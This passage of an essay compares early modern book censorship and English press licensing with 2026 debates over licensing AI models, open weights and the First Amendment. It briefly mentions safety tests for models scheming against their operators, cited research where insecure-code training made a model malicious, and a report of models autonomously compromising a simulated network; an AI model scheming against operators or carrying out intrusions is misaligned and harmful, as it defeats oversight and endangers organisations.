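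But the unexposed firms had gained from their rivals' losses. Compared with 20 firms in German and Swiss cities, where the Roman Index had little force, the exposed Venetian firms lost about three editions a year and the unexposed ones gained about three and a half. About half of the gap between them came from the unexposed firms' gains. If those gains are left out, the exposed firms would have been expected to publish about ten editions a year, so their own loss was about 30%. By the same rough arithmetic, the 27 firms together published only about a tenth less than they would have without the Index.

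Censorship therefore changed who published books in Venice more than it changed how many the city produced. The average exposed firm's yearly market share fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to unexposed firms. The three largest publishers of 1537–46 were all exposed firms, and the three largest of 1578–87 were all unexposed. In a wider sample, exposed firms survived for 38 fewer years than the others. An average of 5.5 new firms entered the trade each year before 1559 and seven each year afterwards. There is no comparison group for this figure, so the rise may have had causes other than censorship.

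The exposed firms' losses came almost entirely from publishing fewer legal books. Banned titles made up only 3.5% of what these firms had published between 1520 and 1547, and leaving them out of the count barely changes the gap. Literature fell most, and nearly all of that fall was in Italian and other everyday languages. The fall in religious books was smaller and not statistically significant.

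Comino and colleagues offer three explanations. Publishers of poetry and drama lacked the skills and contacts to switch to safer subjects. They could not predict what the censors would ban next, since the rules of 1564 prohibited obscene books without defining obscenity. Readers and authors may also have avoided publishers with a damaged reputation. The data cannot show how much each explanation matters.

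Firms with many banned titles did not lose more than firms with only a few. This could be because a single banned book could ruin a publisher's reputation, or because the exposed firms were declining for some unrelated reason. The comparison group also had only nine firms, so the success of two or three of them could have a large effect on the result. The timing supports censorship as the explanation. The gap between the exposed firms and the comparison group opened in 1559, when enforcement began. Officials began systematic inspections of shops and warehouses in 1569, and by 1585 the gap had grown to nearly ten editions a year.

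### Scholars in Italy and China

Censorship may also have affected where scholars lived and what they wrote. Becker and colleagues find that when a city printed 10% more forbidden books, about 0.4% more notable people moved there in the following decade, after allowing for the city's total output. The correlation was strongest for academics. It may not be causal, because a tolerant city could have attracted both dissident printers and scholars.

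In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) collected data on members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues. The median fell from 93 for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole went from 53 to 51. In the earlier period, the Church mainly censored the most productive scholars, and the median censored scholar had nearly 1,200 publications.

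To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, the two economists built a model with two kinds of book, "compliant" and "revolutionary". Each generation of authors learns from the books the last one left behind, and printers choose the kind that looks more promising. The Church removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books. If m is the revolutionary share of books in one generation, the share in the next is:

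(1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

The squares mean that whichever kind of book is ahead tends to pull further ahead, because a larger stock gives the next generation more good ideas to build on. Without censorship, revolutionary books eventually take over if they start with more than 50% of the total and die out if they start with less. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18% of revolutionary books, which raises the tipping point to about 55%. They put the revolutionary share in 1470–1539 at 52%, between the two tipping points. In their simulation, that share falls to 29% by 1680–1749 with censorship and rises to 62% without it.

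They estimate that average log publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher without censorship, at 6.0 instead of 4.2. Because these are natural logarithms, the difference of 1.8 means about six times as many publications, not 43% more, using an average that gives less weight to a few very prolific authors. About half of the effect comes from talent shifting to safer subjects, which the model treats as a choice by printers. The rest comes from the loss of books that later authors would have learned from. Under other assumptions, the 43% figure ranges from 27% to 59%.

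The result depends heavily on the model. Its starting share of 52% is so close to the tipping points that revolutionary books would have declined even without censorship if the share had been slightly lower. The main version also allows for only one other cause of decline, Italy's falling income, which has about a quarter of the effect of censorship. The estimated effect of censorship could therefore include damage that the Inquisition did by frightening scholars, as Gingerich thought Galileo's trial had. But Blasutto and de la Croix tested a version in which authors and printers censor themselves out of fear, and its result stayed within the range above. The model also roughly reproduces Britain's rise when they set censorship to zero and start Britain from a lower level of knowledge.

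The study is not fully independent of the one by Becker and colleagues. Blasutto and de la Croix also tested a version in which Italian states enforced the bans imperfectly, and set the strength of enforcement to match Becker and colleagues' estimates. All three studies also take their lists of banned books from the same historian, J. M. De Bujanda.

Some evidence comes from outside Europe. In eighteenth-century China, the Qing emperors banned books and punished writers over passages they considered disloyal. Becker and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Xue found that this persecution had lasting effects on literacy. If so, the harm spread well beyond the writers and their readers. But the Qing persecuted people as well as banning books, so the finding is only weak evidence of what a ban would do by itself.

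### What counts of printed books miss

A catalogue of editions records where a book was printed, so a copy printed in Basel and smuggled into Venice counts only toward Basel's output. Comino and colleagues think the Venetian black market was small and dealt mostly in religious works. They rely on the historian Paul Grendler, who judged that the authorities had "quarantined all but a few Italians against Protestant literature". Catalogues of printed books also leave out texts copied by hand.

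Destroyed books could also distort the results, because the Venetian data include only editions with at least one surviving copy. If inquisitors burned every copy of an edition, the data would omit it, and the fall in output would seem larger than it was. Comino and colleagues found over 90% of the banned books in their catalogue, which is reassuring, although other editions of those books may have disappeared.

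The counts also don't show who read a book or whether it persuaded them. The Church gave some theologians, jurists and scholars permission to read forbidden works. According to The New York Review of Books, librarians in Protestant Oxford used the Index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship.

Both the statistical and the archival evidence show that borders mattered, as they did for owners of Copernicus's book and for Leipzig's printers. The two kinds of evidence seem to differ on how well bans worked because they measure different things. The economists measure what printers produced after a ban, while the archival count, in which only one in twelve of the surviving European copies of Copernicus has Rome's corrections, measures what owners did with books they already had. The authorities in Venice could inspect a publisher's warehouse and confiscate his stock, but the Church needed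 hundreds of owners across Europe to correct their own copies of Copernicus, and most did not.

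## How the history of print licensing is applied to AI

American judges have used the history of English press licensing to explain what freedom of the press means, so courts could strike down a law requiring permits for AI models for reasons that go back to the Licensing Act. Policy writers use the same history more loosely, mostly to warn about who gains from controlling a new technology.

### From Blackstone to the rule against prior restraint

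After licensing ended, English law relied on punishment after publication. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and wrote that an author who publishes something criminal must take the consequences. He objected that licensing let one man decide every disputed point in learning, religion and government according to his prejudices.

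The US Supreme Court built on this definition in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it struck down a state law that let judges shut down "scandalous" newspapers. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes quoted Blackstone and wrote that the chief purpose of guaranteeing a free press was to prevent previous restraints on publication. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Court sided with a Jehovah's Witness who had handed out religious literature without the city manager's permission. Hughes cited Milton and wrote that the struggle for a free press had been "primarily directed against the power of the licensor". Blackstone accepted punishment after publication, but American courts have since limited that as well.

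In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids a publication outright, often by court order, while an administrative one requires a permit before publication, as the Licensing Act did.

Courts almost never allow the classic kind of prior restraint. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a court can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The phrase comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, so the test is less settled than they suggest. In 1979 a federal district court did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after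 another newspaper published a letter on the subject, and no higher court ruled on it.

### Would a release permit survive in court?

The rule against prior restraint matters here only if publishing a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Computer code sometimes counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to export his encryption software, and publishing it online counted as exporting it. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, though its opinion does not bind other courts. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and expect courts to protect training algorithms,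 which engineers discuss with one another, but probably not weights, since nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what models produce is protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because a developer who chooses training data and guardrails is making editorial decisions. Salib, by contrast, argues that a chatbot's opinions are neither its user's nor its maker's, so there is no protected speaker. But he accepts that courts would give AI outputs some weaker protection, as they do when a government regulates loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues similarly and concedes that some laws on AI could be unconstitutional.

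Salib is convincing about the speaker, but Barthold's argument doesn't depend on there being a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down limits on mailing foreign communist propaganda to Americans because the limits violated the recipients' rights. A government that kept a model from the public because of the model's politics would face the same objection.

Even if models are speech, Mark and Scher think a permit system could survive in court. Laws that restrict particular topics or views face strict scrutiny, so they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the hours for loudspeakers, needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests can be content-neutral if they check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming against the model's operators.

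Mark and Scher admit that the line is blurry, because language models mostly act by writing text. A test for whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is a test of what it writes about a topic, so a court could well apply strict scrutiny. They think such a test might still survive that scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The case helps them less than they suppose, because the ban covered only support coordinated with the groups, and a developer who publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone. The Court also stressed that independent advocacy remained legal.

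*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a retitled version of the study, comes with a note describing it as a starting point because the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. He thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them.

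Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This precaution is sensible because the protections give the system a chance of surviving if the courts decide that weights are speech, and otherwise do little more than slow the government down.

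Mark and Scher list four protections that the Supreme Court has required in cases about film censorship, parades and adult businesses. The law must set clear standards, the official must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal.

Suppose Congress has set up a permit system with these protections, and a company applies to publish a new model's weights. The agency's testers find that the model can take over a simulated corporate network in nine runs out of ten. The agency refuses the permit, and the company sues.

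A company can run the test before applying if the statute names the test and the failing score, and a judge can check whether the agency followed the rule. If the statute only says "unsafe", the agency has about as much discretion as licensers had over "offensive" books under the Licensing Act of 1662, and would probably lose in court. The agency must also decide within a fixed time, or it could block a model by doing nothing. The Licensing Act set no deadline and gave booksellers no appeal.

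The burden of proof is the most awkward requirement. Mark and Scher model their permits partly on drug approval, in which the company must show that its product is safe. But under the free-speech cases, the agency would have to show a judge why a model is too dangerous to publish. To do so, it might have to reveal how the attack worked, which it would rather keep secret.

Mark and Scher go too far in saying that a content-neutral system could do without these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which they cite, the Court still required standards clear enough to guide the official. If the agency had refused the permit because the model criticised the president, no procedure would make the refusal lawful.

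### Who shapes the rules

*Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025) examines English press law from the late fifteenth to the early eighteenth century. The authorities first supported printing and then restricted it. Competing interest groups shaped the rules, economic power largely determined the outcome, and corrections came only after serious disruption. Cinar concludes that influencing the rules took money and a direct stake in the technology. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he adds that preventing monopoly and censorship depended on involving diverse voices, and compares the printers' influence to that of today's large technology companies.

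The Stationers' monopoly fits this account well, but other cases fit less well. Venetian publishers, for example, also had money and a direct stake, but they could not stop the Roman Index. Consulting several groups does not guarantee a better law either, since the Licensing Act combined the wishes of several lobbies and still kept the monopoly. England's history shows that a government can end up protecting an industry it relies on to enforce its rules, but one country is not enough to establish how often this happens or whether wider consultation would have prevented it.

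### American practice in 2026

No US statute requires a licence for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. By October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

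Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the promise not to license means nothing if officials can severely restrict models without clearance whenever they feel "spooked". Lawfare notes that the government can also impose conditions on any company that wants federal contracts. Such control is looser than the Licensing Act of 1662, under which a bookseller knew that he needed a licence and whom to ask. It is closer to English practice just before the Act, when the king banned particular books by proclamation.

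The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes limits on such emergency orders. Before suspending public access to a model, the executive would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The finding would give others a record to challenge, but the reviewer would be Congress, not necessarily a judge.

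Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more formal system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A power to block differs from a licence because the developer may proceed unless told to stop, but the practical difference may be small if evaluators are already on site and can stop a training run.

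David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation for their own benefit, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that people have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established firms. He would rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, much as the Commons relied on the common law in 1695.

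Unlike the charter of 1557, which restricted who could print, Amodei's plan would not reserve AI development for named companies, and its waiting period would slow Anthropic too. But large firms can absorb the cost of assessments and resident evaluators more easily than newcomers, so Sacks's charge has some force whatever Amodei's motives. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) partly address this problem by proposing to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would spare small firms the burden, though large ones could still lobby over the rules.

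Open-weight models are the subject of a separate dispute. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends them as a way to spread AI through the economy and give Americans more control over the technology they use. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while seeking to ban everything that makes such models good. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that publishing the weights should not exempt a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. That argument is fair, but it leaves open what a developer should do if a risk can be reduced enough only by keeping the weights private.

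### Testing the comparison

Print licensing and AI licensing differ most in what they assess, at least as their supporters describe them. The licensers of 1662 approved opinions, while the AI proposals mainly concern capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a network. A tester can measure capabilities without asking what anyone ought to believe.

Licensing print and licensing AI both rely on a chokepoint. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is harder to hide than a press in a London back room. But a reader could not use a book to print more copies, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can copy, run and modify them. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government that acted after that point would depend on the cooperation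 of people who already had copies, as Rome did with the owners of Copernicus's book. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models.

Models that stay on a company's own servers are easier to control than books were. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because its customers had no copies. No early modern censor could recall a whole edition once readers had it.

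The English system had bad gatekeepers, since the Stationers' Company had a stake in illegal printing and the licensers were overworked. The Atlantic Council reports a similar strain at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, which is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. Private evaluators could do the testing instead, but if developers choose and pay them, they might be as reluctant to find fault as the Company's wardens were. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, points out that few clear rules limit the government's power to punish AI companies, and worries about the companies' freedom of expression. English officials were similarly free to choose whom to charge.

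Early modern censors from Leipzig to London had trouble controlling foreign books. Chinese open-weight models are harder to control because customs officers can inspect shipments of books, but downloads don't pass through customs. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which mainly restricts what others may sell to them. That would not stop Americans from running models they had already downloaded. But the Chinese government was also considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Those restrictions might reduce future supply, much as Leipzig's printers would have had nowhere to go if the neighbouring ruler had also banned Luther.

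Books and AI models differ most in how they cause harm. A book has to persuade a reader to act, while a model can act itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result does not show what they would do to a well-defended company. But if someone published the weights of a model this capable, users could remove many of its safeguards.

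AI that can carry out an intrusion by itself strengthens Bohun's argument that punishment after publication comes too late. The Commons could accept that risk with print because readers still had to decide what to do. An AI intruder doesn't wait for a reader's decision, so there is less time to respond. Such intrusions also weaken Dickinson's case for relying on lawsuits, which work best when the victim can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay.

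But models also produce speech, and a review of what they can do could turn into control of what they say. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the documents in which developers set out a model's values are the most powerful tool for alignment, and that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. Even a narrow test can affect a model's behavior in other areas. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. They think a better understanding of models could reduce such side effects. They also distinguish safety testing from real censorship, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's avoidance of discussing the Tiananmen Square protests.

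The distinction is sound, but a licensing agency with a vague mandate could move from one to the other without a new law. The Commons had the same worry about the word "offensive" in 1695. The degree of danger depends on the test. An examiner can score a network intrusion by checking whether the model got in, but a test for "harmful persuasion" would require the examiner to decide, as the licenser had to in 1662, which opinions people ought not to be persuaded of.
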